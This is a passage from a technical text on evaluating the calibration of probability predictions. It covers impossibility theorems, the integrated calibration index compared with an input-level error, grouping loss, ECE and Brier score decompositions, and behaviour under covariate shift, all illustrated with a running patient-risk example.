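A single outcome is compatible with almost any η(x), so it cannot reveal m(x) either. A tester with thousands of validation cases might still hope to find out whether a model's predictions are close to η in general, without knowing η at any particular input. Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017), in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They consider a fixed model f and any test that looks at n validation cases and then accepts or rejects the model. The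 test should do two things:

- accept with probability above 2/3 if the predictions equal the true risks;
- accept with probability below 1/3 if the l1 distance, their name for the average of m(x) over all inputs, is greater than B/2.

Here B is the average of f(x) or 1 − f(x), whichever is smaller. The theorem assumes that every input has a probability below 1/(10n²), which is one in ten million with 1,000 validation cases. Gao and colleagues show that no test can then meet both requirements, even if its designer knows the exact distribution of the inputs.

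The proof compares two worlds:

1. In the first world, the model is perfect, so η(x) = f(x) everywhere.
2. To build the second world, toss a coin once for each possible input, with probability f(x) of landing on 1. The result becomes the permanent outcome for that input, so every true risk is now 0 or 1.
3. Draw n validation cases. As long as no input occurs twice, each outcome is a fresh toss of the right coin in either world. Averaged over the ways the coins could have landed, the data look exactly the same.
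4. There are fewer than n² pairs of cases, and each pair matches with probability at most 1/(10n²). The chance of any repeat is therefore at most 1/10.
5. A test that accepts the perfect model with probability 2/3 must then accept it in at least one version of the second world with probability 2/3 − 1/10, or about 0.57. But m(x) in that world is either f(x) or 1 − f(x), so it averages at least B, and the test should have accepted with probability below 1/3.

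Suppose the patients in the running example differed in so many recorded details that no input repeated. The model predicts 0.4 for 80% of source patients and 0.9 for the rest, so B is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. No test could then reliably distinguish a perfect model from one whose predictions are wrong by 0.34 on average.

The theorem is much weaker for models whose predictions are all close to 0 or 1. If a model gives everyone a risk of 1%, B is only 0.01. The outcomes also limit the average error more tightly, because the average of m(x) cannot exceed the average distance between predictions and outcomes. If 1% of these people have the event, that distance is about 0.02, so the average error is at most two percentage points, which can still be large for a rare disease.

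Models that look well calibrated can have large gaps between predicted and true probabilities at individual inputs. Gao and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial documents of about 200 words each from a statistical topic model, which let them compute the true probability that a document belonged to a given topic. They fitted a logistic regression to the words. Its predictions differed from the true probabilities by 0.127 on average, compared with 0.202 for a model that predicts the topic's overall rate for every document. Yet within any range of scores, the expected and actual numbers of documents on the topic differed by only about 0.8% of all documents.

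In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) call this hidden part of the error the grouping loss, because it arises when a model gives the same score to cases with different true probabilities. They developed a way to approximate it and found it in modern image and text networks, notably under distribution shift.

Zhao and colleagues' Proposition 1, which covers numerical outcomes, also depends on replacing random outcomes with permanent ones. Their forecaster outputs a whole distribution for, say, the price of a house. If the forecast is right for that input, the share of the predicted distribution that lies below the actual price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They measure miscalibration by how far the share's actual distribution is from this even spread.

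In the world with permanent outcomes, the share at each input is a single number, so it is at least 1/4 away from an even spread. Exact repeats have probability zero here, so the argument need not allow for them, and some version of this world passes the test at least as often as the original. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no training method can guarantee individual calibration without assumptions, because the guarantee would serve as a test.

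Liu, Cai and Li (2023), in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, object that when the outcome is certain, this result's measure of miscalibration puts even a forecaster who knew the outcome in advance at least 1/4 away from an even spread. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the proof also works if the outcomes in the second world vary very slightly, and a perfect forecaster would then count as calibrated. The objection also doesn't apply to the theorem of Gao and colleagues, since a predicted probability of exactly 0 or 1 can be perfectly correct.

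One could ask for an interval for the true risk η(x) of the next case instead of a verdict on the whole model. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies intervals that contain the true risk with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, whatever the distribution of the data. This is a modest requirement, because the 90% is an average over new cases and the interval may fail badly for some inputs. Barber proves that if exact inputs never repeat, such an interval must also contain the actual outcome, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. This is because the guarantee must also hold when the outcome of each case is fixed, and the true risk then equals the outcome.

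These intervals are therefore wide, and collecting more data does not make them narrow. If everyone's true risk is 0.5, a 90% interval must have an average length of at least 0.9. The minimum is 0.75 if everyone's risk is 0.2, and 0.1 if it is 0.02. An interval for η(x) also gives one for m(x), but not a helpful one here. If all we know is that the true risk lies between 0.05 and 0.95, a prediction of 0.4 could be exactly right or off by as much as 0.55.

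Zhao and Ermon (2021), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, accept that nobody can check individual predictions and propose that forecasters insure people against errors in them. In their example, a service tells Alice that a product has a 50% chance of working for her. She would gain $10 if it works and lose $2 if it doesn't, so she expects to gain $4. She then bets with the service, paying it $6 if the product works and receiving $6 if it doesn't. She now gains $4 either way, so she is protected from m(x) without anyone having to know it. If the true probability is 10%, the service loses $4.80 on average, but it makes many such bets and can adjust its later forecasts so that its average loss approaches zero.

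### Repeated inputs

The impossibility results all depend on inputs almost never repeating. If there are only a few possible inputs, such as three kinds of patient, we can count outcomes separately for each one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the width of intervals for η(x) then shrinks to zero as the sample grows, even without assumptions about η.

Even two outcomes at the same input are far more useful than one. Call them Y₁ and Y₂ and multiply their differences from the prediction:

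(Y₁ − f(x)) × (Y₂ − f(x)).

Because the two outcomes are independent, the average of this product is (η(x) − f(x))², the squared gap. For example, suppose two patients of kind A each have a prediction of 0.4 and a true risk of 0.2. The product is 0.36 if both have the event, 0.16 if neither does and −0.24 if only one does. The probabilities are 0.04, 0.64 and 0.32, so the average is 0.0144 + 0.1024 − 0.0768 = 0.04, which is 0.2². A single pair gives almost no information about the squared gap at its own input, and its product can even be negative, which a squared gap cannot be, but the average over many pairs is informative.

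Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, use an estimate that equals this product when an input occurs twice and also covers inputs that occur more often. They add up the estimates from all repeated inputs and use the total to set the width of a confidence interval around each prediction. The interval is narrow only if the predictions were close to the truth at the repeated inputs. Its width is the same everywhere, except where it is cut off at 0 or 1, and the guarantee again holds on average over new cases.

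The intervals can be narrow even when few inputs repeat. If there are M equally common inputs, a sample of n cases contains about n²/(2M) pairs with the same input. A sample of 1,000 cases from 10,000 possible inputs contains about 50 such pairs, even though it misses at least 90% of the inputs. Lee and Barber prove that the intervals can shrink to zero if M is much smaller than n², but not if it is much larger. The smallest possible width is proportional to M^(1/4) / n^(1/2), so 100 times as many cases make the intervals ten times narrower.

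Under covariate shift, this guarantee applies to new cases from the source, but not necessarily to cases from the target. Most repeats in a source sample are of inputs common in the source, and small gaps at those inputs do not rule out large gaps at inputs common only in the target.

### Similar inputs

If inputs do not repeat, we can assume that similar inputs have similar risks. A standard version of this assumption, the Lipschitz condition, is that the risks at two inputs differ by at most a fixed number L times the distance between them. We can then estimate η(x) by averaging the outcomes of all cases within a distance h of x. The true risks of these neighbours differ from η(x) by at most L × h. A smaller h lowers this limit but leaves fewer neighbours, which increases the error due to chance.

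With the best choice of h, the typical error is proportional to n^(−1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. Halving the error takes 8 times as many cases with one feature, 4,096 times as many with ten, and about four billion times as many with thirty.

Liu and colleagues prove that this rate also holds for estimating the quantiles of a numerical outcome, and that no method can do better in general. They also cite a classical result that convergence can be arbitrarily slow without such an assumption. So, as they argue, smoothness makes individual calibration possible in principle. But Zhao and colleagues doubt that such assumptions help much when there are many features, and the figures for ten and thirty features support that doubt.

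Liu and colleagues partly remedy this by fitting a good model first and then studying its errors instead of the outcomes. The errors usually change less steeply from one input to the next, so L is smaller. With ten features, halving L reduces their bound on the mean squared error by a factor of about three. For predicted risks, this suggests estimating the signed gap f(x) − η(x) directly, since it may change less steeply than η(x).

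The analyst must still choose L, or at least defend a choice. Barber notes that if an interval must also remain valid for rougher functions, a method cannot estimate the smoothness from the data and use that estimate to narrow the interval at a given input.

A less ambitious approach is to give up on m(x) itself and estimate the average error in a neighbourhood of x. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, define the local calibration error for classifiers that state how confident they are in their chosen class:

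LCE(x) = |Σ k(x, xᵢ) × (cᵢ − aᵢ)| / Σ k(x, xᵢ).

Here cᵢ is the model's confidence in case i, and aᵢ is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. The weight k(x, xᵢ) is larger when case i is more similar to x. The sums include only cases whose confidence falls in the same narrow range as the confidence at x.

Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are, so Luo and colleagues compare features from another neural network. A bandwidth controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. With a very large bandwidth, every case in the confidence range counts equally, and the result is the ordinary calibration error for that range. With a very small bandwidth, the formula compares the confidence with a single outcome, and the largest local error rises to 1. Luo and colleagues chose values in between by looking at how the largest error changed with the bandwidth.

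Luo and colleagues applied the measure to ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies photographs. In the confidence range with the best overall calibration, average confidence and accuracy differed by 0.0061, but the local calibration error averaged 0.0411. They infer that the network was overconfident about some clusters of similar images and underconfident about others. Some of the gap between the two figures could be noise, because the absolute value of a noisy average is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. In the range with the worst overall calibration, the two figures were closer, at 0.0746 and 0.0629.

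The local error can also be too small. If patients of kinds A and B are close together in feature space, their gaps of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel in the source, as they do in an ordinary calibration curve. The method can therefore miss an error if the features don't separate the cases that have it from other cases.

Miscalibration is again hardest to measure at rare inputs. Luo and colleagues prove that the required number of cases is roughly proportional to 1/α⁴, where α measures how much weight an average case has at the most isolated input. If α halves, the bound requires 16 times as many cases. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) extends local calibration to several classes and gives a method for training networks to achieve it. Its guarantee also holds only as the sample grows without limit, and the paper notes that averages over neighbours can be noticeably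 biased in finite samples.

### Simulated inputs

A simulation such as Ebrahim's avoids all these difficulties, because m(x) is a simple subtraction. The same idea works for language models. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) introduces Sys1Cal-v1, a dataset of artificial questions that each have an exact probability, which lets researchers check a model's answers one by one. The questions come from templates and a limited set of probability problems, and the dataset's developers acknowledge that it covers little of the variety of real language. A model's errors on such questions, or on simulated patients, may be quite different from its errors on real ones.

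## From errors at each input to one number: the integrated calibration index

A hospital choosing between two risk calculators needs one number for each. The obvious number is the average error among the patients it will treat, which can be calculated in two ways. The input-level index averages the errors at the individual inputs. The score-level index averages the errors after those of opposite sign have cancelled among patients with the same predicted risk. Statisticians publish this second index as the "integrated calibration index" (ICI). In the target population of the running example, the input-level index is 0.14 and the score-level index is 0.10.

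### Averaging over inputs

The input-level index is the average of the pointwise miscalibration m(x) over the target distribution q:

input-level index = ∫ m(x) q(x) dx = E[|f(X) − η(X)|].

The integral adds up the errors at all inputs, weighting each by how common the input is in the target. When the inputs fall into a few categories, it becomes a sum. In the example, 10% of target patients are of kind A, 60% of kind B and 30% of kind C, so the index is

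0.1 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.14.

On average, a target patient's predicted risk differs from the true risk by 14 percentage points. The index is zero only if f(x) = η(x) at every input that occurs in the target. Errors at inputs that never occur there do not affect the index.

### Averaging over scores

Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, start from the calibration curve instead. Write c(s) for the event rate among cases with score s, and φ(s) for the density of the scores, which describes how common each score is. Then

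ICI = ∫₀¹ |s − c(s)| φ(s) ds.

The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal, weighted by the share of patients who receive each score. In the target population, 70 of every 100 patients score 0.4. Ten of them are of kind A and 60 of kind B, so we expect 2 + 36 = 38 events, a rate of 0.543. The curve is therefore 0.143 above the diagonal at 0.4. The other 30 patients score 0.9, where the curve lies on the diagonal. The ICI is 0.7 × 0.143 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.10.

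The published index thus averages over scores, not over inputs. The notation makes this easy to miss. Austin and Steyerberg write x for a predicted probability and f(x) for the distance between the curve and the diagonal, so their definition, ∫ f(x)φ(x)dx, looks like an average over inputs to anyone who uses x for the input. But they state that they are measuring moderate calibration.

The idea goes back to the statistician Frank Harrell, who summarised a calibration curve by Emax, its largest distance from the diagonal. He also suggested, in a single sentence, using the average distance. The software package rms calculates this average under the name Eavg, which Austin and Steyerberg say is equivalent to their ICI. They add that nobody had described or evaluated it in the peer-reviewed literature.

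They argue for a weighted average because a calibration curve gives the same width to scores that thousands of patients receive and scores that almost nobody receives. A reader may then reject a model because of a range of scores that hardly any patients receive. It is also hard to tell by eye which of two curves is closer to the diagonal, especially if they are in different papers.

### E50, E90 and Emax

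Besides the mean of the distances |s − c(s)|, Austin and Steyerberg define E50, the median distance among the patients in the test sample, and E90, the 90th percentile.

Suppose one model is off by 0.25 for the 1% of patients with the highest scores and by 0.01 for everyone else. A second model is off by 0.05 for everyone.

| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| ICI | 0.012 | 0.05 |
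| E50 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| E90 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Emax | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The second model looks much better by Emax and much worse by the other three measures. Austin and Steyerberg saw a similar reversal among four models for predicting death after a heart attack. A random forest had the lowest Emax but the highest ICI.

Whether the first model is preferable depends on who the 1% are. If they are the patients for whom doctors consider a dangerous operation, an error of 0.25 matters a lot. Austin and Steyerberg accept that errors at high risk may be more important in some settings, and suggest calculating the measures within a chosen range of scores. They also argue that no single ICI value marks acceptable calibration in every setting, and recommend the ICI mainly for comparing models.

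Comparing studies is harder because their scores may have different distributions. Austin and Steyerberg propose an "adjusted" ICI, which uses one study's score distribution as the weights for the other. This changes φ but not the calibration curve, so it cannot correct for a change in the mix of patients at a given score. In the example, the source's calibration curve lies on the diagonal, so the adjusted ICI would be zero for any choice of weights.

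Statisticians have since extended the index to survival data, which record when each patient has the event. They choose a time, such as five years, and compare the predicted probability of an event by then with the observed one. Some patients leave the study before five years, so their outcomes at that time are unknown and statisticians have to estimate the calibration curve with a survival model. Another version, for competing risks, also accounts for events that rule out the one of interest, as when a patient dies in an accident and can no longer have a heart attack.

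### Why the score-level index is never the larger one

Calculated in the same population, the score-level index is at most as large as the input-level index. The proof has three steps:

1. Take all cases with score s. Each has f(X) = s, and their event rate c(s) is the average of their true risks. So s − c(s) is the average of their signed gaps, f(X) − η(X).
2. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Therefore |s − c(s)| ≤ E[m(X) | f(X) = s].
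3. Average both sides over the scores. The left side becomes the score-level index, and the right side becomes the input-level index.

The two indices differ because errors of opposite sign partly cancel in the score-level index. In the target, the overestimate for kind A contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the underestimate for kind B contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The input-level index adds these to get 0.14, while the score-level index subtracts the smaller from the larger to get 0.10.

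The indices are equal if, at each score, no patient's risk is overestimated while another's is underestimated. This holds for a model that overestimates every risk. It also holds if no two inputs share a score, as when the model uses only age and the predicted risk rises steadily with age. When a model uses several variables, many combinations of their values usually lead to the same score. A young patient with high blood pressure may get the same predicted risk as an older one with normal blood pressure, and that prediction may be too high for one and too low for the other.

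The input-level index can be much larger than the score-level index. If everyone scores 0.5, and half of the patients have a true risk of 0 and the other half a true risk of 1, the score-level index is 0 and the input-level index is 0.5. If the event rate among patients with score s is c, their average m(x) is largest when every true risk is 0 or 1, and it then equals s(1 − c) + c(1 − s). In the target population, this maximum is 0.509 at a score of 0.4, 0.18 at a score of 0.9, and 0.41 overall. So even someone who knew the exact event rate at each score could conclude only that the input-level index is between 0.10 and 0.41.

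The inequality does not hold for medians. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.4 for every patient, while the true risk is 0.4 for 60% of patients and 0.9 for the other 40%. The event rate is 0.6, so E50 is 0.2. But the median of m(x) is zero, because the prediction is correct for most patients.

### Scores that are almost equal

The score-level index can jump when predictions barely change. Suppose the developers adjust the model in the running example to predict 0.401 for kind A and 0.399 for kind B. No prediction moves by more than 0.001, but the two kinds no longer share a score, so their errors no longer cancel. The score-level index in the target rises from 0.10 to 0.141, while the input-level index rises only from 0.14 to 0.141.

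An analyst with real data would hardly notice the jump. Estimates of the calibration curve pool cases with similar scores, so the estimated index would stay near 0.10.

Some theorists prefer measures without such jumps. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) describes the distance to calibration, the average amount by which the predictions would have to move to become calibrated. In the target, the smallest change that calibrates the model moves the predictions for kinds A and B to 0.543. The distance is 0.10 before the adjustment and almost exactly the same after it.

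### Other names for the two averages

The l1 distance of Gao and colleagues is the input-level index under another name.

Words such as "true" and "oracle" do not reliably show which average a paper means. They often indicate only that exact probabilities replace observed outcomes. The "true calibration error" in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) is the average absolute or squared distance between each prediction and the true calibration curve, so it is a score-level measure. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses "Oracle ECE" for an error calculated within ranges of scores. In one of its simulations, what appear to be true probabilities replace the outcomes, while its experiments on tables and images use the original labels.

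Ebrahim reports a "true ICI" in a study of artificial patients whose true risks are known. He could have averaged m(x) directly, but he fits a smooth curve of true risk against prediction and averages the distance between each prediction and the curve. Errors of opposite sign at the same prediction can still cancel. Because the smoothing is imperfect, even a predictor that output the exact true risks had a true ICI between 0.0008 and 0.0041, although its input-level index would be exactly zero.

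With 3,000 development patients and an event rate of 10%, a penalised logistic regression had an average true ICI between 0.006 and 0.009 in all four of his main scenarios. One scenario included interactions between predictors that the regression left out. The regression probably made larger errors for individual patients in that scenario, but many of these errors probably cancelled among patients with the same score.

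### The squared version and the grouping loss

For squared errors, the difference between the two levels has an exact formula:

E[(f(X) − η(X))²] = E[(f(X) − c(f(X)))²] + E[Var(η(X) | f(X))].

The left side is the mean squared gap, the squared counterpart of the input-level index. The first term on the right is the squared calibration error, the counterpart of the ICI. The second term is the variance of the true risks among cases with the same score, averaged over the scores.

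To see why, we can split each gap into the sum of f(X) − c(f(X)) and c(f(X)) − η(X). Among cases with the same score, the first part is constant and the second averages to zero, because c is the average of their true risks. The cross term in the squared sum therefore averages to zero, leaving only the two squares.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the two terms on the right the calibration loss and the grouping loss. The second name comes from Meelis Kull and Peter Flach's 2015 work. In the target population, the calibration loss is 0.7 × 0.143² = 0.0143. Among the patients who score 0.4, one in seven has a true risk of 0.2 and the rest have a true risk of 0.6, so the variance of their true risk is 0.0196. The grouping loss is 0.7 × 0.0196 = 0.0137. The two losses add up to the mean squared gap, 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.028. A calibration curve would therefore show about half of the squared error.

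The absolute version has no such formula, but the squared version bounds it on both sides. Because m(x) is at most 1, its square is at most m(x), so the input-level index is at least the mean squared gap. The index is also at most the square root of the mean squared gap. In the example, the index is 0.14, which lies between 0.028 and 0.167.

Recalibration replaces each score with the event rate observed at that score, which removes the calibration loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that perfect recalibration does not change the grouping loss. If we replace the score 0.4 with 0.543 in the target, the ICI falls to zero, but the input-level index falls only to 0.069.

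Recalibration always reduces the mean squared gap unless the model is already calibrated, but it can increase the input-level index. Suppose that, among patients who score 0.4, 60% have a true risk of 0.4 and 40% have a true risk of 0.9. The input-level index is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Recalibration changes the prediction to 0.6, which is too high by 0.2 for the majority and too low by 0.3 for the rest, so the index rises to 0.24 while the mean squared gap falls from 0.10 to 0.06. This happens because recalibration predicts the mean true risk, which minimises squared error, whereas the median minimises absolute error.

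### How large is the grouping loss in practice?

Since the true risks are unknown, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss:

1. Sort the cases into 15 ranges of scores.
2. Within each range, use half of the data to divide the cases into regions with different event rates. For this they use a decision tree, which splits cases by asking a series of questions about their features.
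3. With the other half, measure the event rate in each region and calculate how much these rates vary within a range of scores.
4. Subtract the variation that chance alone would produce, and the variation that arises because each range contains slightly different scores.

For example, if half of the cases with a score of 0.7 are in a region with an event rate of 0.6 and the other half are in a region with a rate of 0.8, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.01. It may be higher, because the true risks can also vary within a region.

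Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection. They tested the networks on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and similar versions of the same objects. The event was the network's top choice being correct. They also tested BART, a text model that judges whether a question is about a given topic, on topics from its training and on new ones. The table gives some of their estimates. "Recalibrated" means that the scores were replaced using isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the outcomes.

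| Model and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss, at least | Grouping loss when recalibrated, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large, ordinary photographs | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-R | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ViT L-16, ImageNet-R | 27.4% | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| Inception, ImageNet-R | 27.3% | 0.200 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| BART, topics from training | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
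| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Recalibration reduced the calibration loss of the image networks to 0.001 or less, but had little effect on their grouping loss. For the recalibrated ConvNeXt Large on ImageNet-R, the mean squared gap between the network's confidence and the true probability of a correct answer is therefore at least about 0.06. The typical gap is then about 0.24, even though the calibration curve looks almost perfect.

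The low figure for Inception is only a lower bound on its grouping loss. When a picture is clear, the true probability that a particular answer is correct should be close to 0 or 1, so the full grouping loss of all these image networks is probably much larger than the estimates. Similarly, the small values for ordinary photographs show only that the decision trees found few differences between regions. The stated probabilities could still be wrong for individual photographs.

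*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extends the analysis to large language models, whose confidence in their answers can be right on average but far off for certain types of question.

### When the grouping loss affects decisions

A wrong probability is harmful only if it leads to a wrong decision. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) splits the resulting loss into a part that recalibration can remove and a part that it cannot.

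As with net benefit, treating a patient with true risk η brings a benefit proportional to η − t, where t is the doctor's threshold. Kind C is treated whichever predictions the doctor uses, so only kinds A and B matter. For every 100 target patients, the benefit from treating them is:

| Predictions | Threshold t = 0.3 | Threshold t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (0.4 for A and B) | 17 | 0 |
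| Recalibrated model (0.543 for A and B) | 17 | 3 |
| True risks (0.2 for A, 0.6 for B) | 18 | 6 |

At a threshold of 0.5, miscalibration and grouping each cause a loss of 3 units. At a threshold of 0.3, recalibration makes no difference, because 0.4 and 0.543 both lead to treatment. The score-level index is 0.10 at both thresholds, so it does not show how much recalibration would help. The grouping loss tends to do the most harm when the recalibrated probability is close to the threshold, because the true risks are then likely to fall on both sides of it.

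The same paper tests this on hate-speech detection, with six language models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds. Standard measures of calibration error correlated very poorly with the benefit of recalibration. An estimate that also used the threshold explained 88% of the variation in that benefit. A second estimate, based on the grouping loss, explained about half of the variation in the additional benefit of fine-tuning and similar methods over recalibration, while calibration errors and the Brier score explained at most a tenth. So the ICI is useful for describing a set of probabilities, but a poor basis for deciding whether to spend money on improving them for one particular decision.

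### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they sort the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the event rate there. The ECE is the average of the absolute differences, weighted by the share of cases in each bin. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) pairs it with the maximum calibration error, the largest difference in any bin, which corresponds to Emax.

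The term ECE also has an unbinned meaning. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* attributes the ECE to a 1998 paper by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra and describes it as the average absolute distance between predictions and observed frequencies. For a whole population, this equals the ICI.

The binned version lets errors at different scores in the same bin cancel. Suppose half of the patients score 0.62 and have an event rate of 0.72, while the other half score 0.68 and have an event rate of 0.58. The ICI is 0.10. But a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 has an average prediction of 0.65 and an event rate of 0.65, so the ECE is zero. With exact event rates, the ECE cannot exceed the ICI, for the same reason that the ICI cannot exceed the input-level index.

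In a finite sample, chance differences between predictions and outcomes can raise the estimate instead, especially if there are many small bins. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) reports that the result varied widely with the number of bins, even on artificial data with known probabilities, and that it was unclear how many bins to use. The ICI does not use bins, but the analyst has to choose how much to smooth the curve.

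### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predictions and the outcomes. It contains the calibration loss, the grouping loss and a third term, the irreducible loss, which is the average of η(x)(1 − η(x)). In the target population,

0.0143 + 0.0137 + 0.187 = 0.215.

Most of this total is irreducible, so the Brier score on its own says little about miscalibration.

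The Brier score is much more useful for comparing two models on the same cases. The irreducible loss is the same for both, so the difference between their Brier scores equals the difference between their mean squared gaps, apart from chance. Outcomes can therefore show which model is closer to the true risks, as measured by the mean squared gap, but not how close either one is.

The ICI cannot replace the Brier score in such a comparison. Consider four models in the target population, one of which gives every patient the overall event rate:

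| Predictions for A, B and C | ICI | Input-level index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model: 0.40, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.215 |
| Recalibrated model: 0.54, 0.54, 0.90 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.201 |
| Overall event rate: 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.228 |
| True risks: 0.20, 0.60, 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.187 |

A hospital that selected models by the ICI alone would choose the constant prediction of 0.65 over the original model, although the constant is further from the true risks on average and doesn't distinguish between patients.

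## How the index changes when the inputs shift

Covariate shift leaves m(x) unchanged at every input. It changes only how much weight each error gets in the average. In the running example, the model is off by 0.2 for kinds A and B, who make up 80% of the source but 70% of the target. The input-level index therefore falls slightly, while the score-level index rises from zero:

| | Source | Target |
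|---|---|---|
| Input-level index | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Score-level index (ICI) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Event rate among patients who score 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.543 |

### Limits on the input-level index

Write I(p) for the input-level index in the source and I(q) for the index in the target. Since q(x) = w(x)p(x), the target index is

I(q) = Σ m(x) w(x) p(x),

with an integral instead of a sum if the inputs are continuous. The density ratio averages 1 in the source, so

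I(q) − I(p) = E[(w(X) − 1) × m(X)],

where E is the average over the source. This is the covariance between the density ratio and the error. The index rises if the errors tend to be larger at inputs that become more common. In the example, kind A contributes 0.4 × (−0.75) × 0.2 = −0.06 and kind B contributes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04, which gives the fall of 0.02.

In practice the index probably rises more often than it falls, because models tend to make their largest errors at inputs that were rare in training. In the earlier example with the number of risk factors, the index of the straight line fitted to the source rises from 0.04 to 0.072.

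Nobody can calculate the covariance without knowing m(x), but two simple bounds require less. One uses the total variation distance,

TV = ½ × Σ |q(x) − p(x)|,

which is also the largest difference between the two populations in the share of any group of inputs. It is 0.3 in the running example, where kinds B and C together make up 60% of the source and 90% of the target. If M is the largest value of m(x) in either population, the distance bound is

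|I(q) − I(p)| ≤ M × TV.

To see why, take 100 source patients and turn them into a target population by replacing as few as possible. We have to replace 30 patients of kind A with 20 of kind B and 10 of kind C. Each replacement exchanges one error between 0 and M for another, so it changes the total error by at most M. Thirty replacements therefore change the average by at most 0.3M = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The actual change is smaller because replacing A with B leaves the size of the error at 0.2.

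The other bound uses the largest density ratio, W. Replacing every w(x) in the formula for I(q) by W can only increase the sum, so the ratio bound is

I(q) ≤ W × I(p).

In the example, this gives 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.24, well above the actual 0.14. The smallest ratio gives a lower limit of 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04.

Neither bound can be tightened without more information. If the model were right about kind A and off by 0.2 for kinds B and C, the index would rise from 0.12 to 0.18. The increase is exactly 0.2 × 0.3, and the new index is exactly 1.5 × 0.12.

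The ratio bound is more useful when the source errors are small. A model with an index of 0.01 in the source can have an index of at most 0.015 after this shift, and a model with an index of zero stays at zero. But the ratio bound gives no limit if the ratio itself has no upper limit, as with the two normal distributions centred on −0.5 and 0.5. The distance bound still applies there, because the distance between those distributions is only about 0.38. Since M is usually unknown, a cautious analyst would have to set it to 1, which allows the index to change by up to about 0.38, too much to be reassuring.

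### Why the score-level index has less protection

The ratio bound fails for the score-level index. In the example, the ICI starts at 0, so the bound would keep it at 0 however large the ratio. It instead rises to 0.10, because the errors for kinds A and B no longer cancel completely. The distance bound also fails, because it would allow a change of only 0.06.

A version of the distance bound with twice the limit does hold. It follows from a way of writing calibration error that Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, use in a more general form. Give each score s a weight h(s) between −1 and 1, and calculate the average of

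h(f(X)) × (f(X) − Y).

The score-level index is the largest average any h can produce. The average is largest when h is +1 at scores where the predictions are too high and −1 where they are too low, because this replaces each difference between prediction and event rate with its absolute value.

When 30 of 100 patients are replaced as before, each replacement exchanges one signed gap between −M and M for another, for any fixed h. Each can change the total by up to 2M rather than M, so the score-level index changes by at most 2 × M × TV, or 0.12 in the example. The 20 replacements of A by B each change the gap from +0.2 to −0.2, and the 10 replacements of A by C each change it from +0.2 to 0. Together they change the index by 0.10.

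This limit is little help to someone who has only a calibration curve, because M is the largest gap at a single input and the curve may not show it. In the earlier example, everyone scores 0.5 and the true risk is 0 for half of the patients and 1 for the rest, so the ICI is zero. If the target population contains only the patients with a true risk of 1, the ICI rises to 0.5, although no input has become more than twice as common. The input-level index is 0.5 in both populations.

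The score-level index never exceeds the input-level index in the same population, so the ratio bound on the input-level index also limits the score-level index. In the running example, knowing that the source's input-level index is 0.16 would be enough to conclude that the target's ICI is at most 0.24, but knowing only that the source's ICI is zero would not be.

### When the calibration curve stays the same

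A moderately calibrated model remains so after the shift if the event rate at each score is the same in both populations. Dong and colleagues express this as the Expectation Consistency Condition. For a binary outcome, the event rate at score s is unchanged if and only if

E_p[η(X) | f(X) = s] = E_q[η(X) | f(X) = s],

where the subscripts show which population supplies the inputs.

The proof uses the law of total probability. In either population, the event rate at a score is the weighted average of η over the inputs with that score. Covariate shift leaves η unchanged, so the two event rates are equal exactly when the two averages of η are equal.

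The theorem is useful because it shows which part of the shift matters, though it is close to a restatement of what it means for the curve to stay the same. Dong and colleagues stress that the condition is much weaker than requiring p and q to be equal, because only the average true risk at each score has to match. In the running example, the condition holds at a score of 0.9, where all patients are of kind C, and fails at 0.4, where the average true risk rises from 0.4 to 0.543.

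We can also write the target average in terms of the source:

E_q[η(X) | f(X) = s] = E_p[w(X)η(X) | f(X) = s] / E_p[w(X) | f(X) = s].

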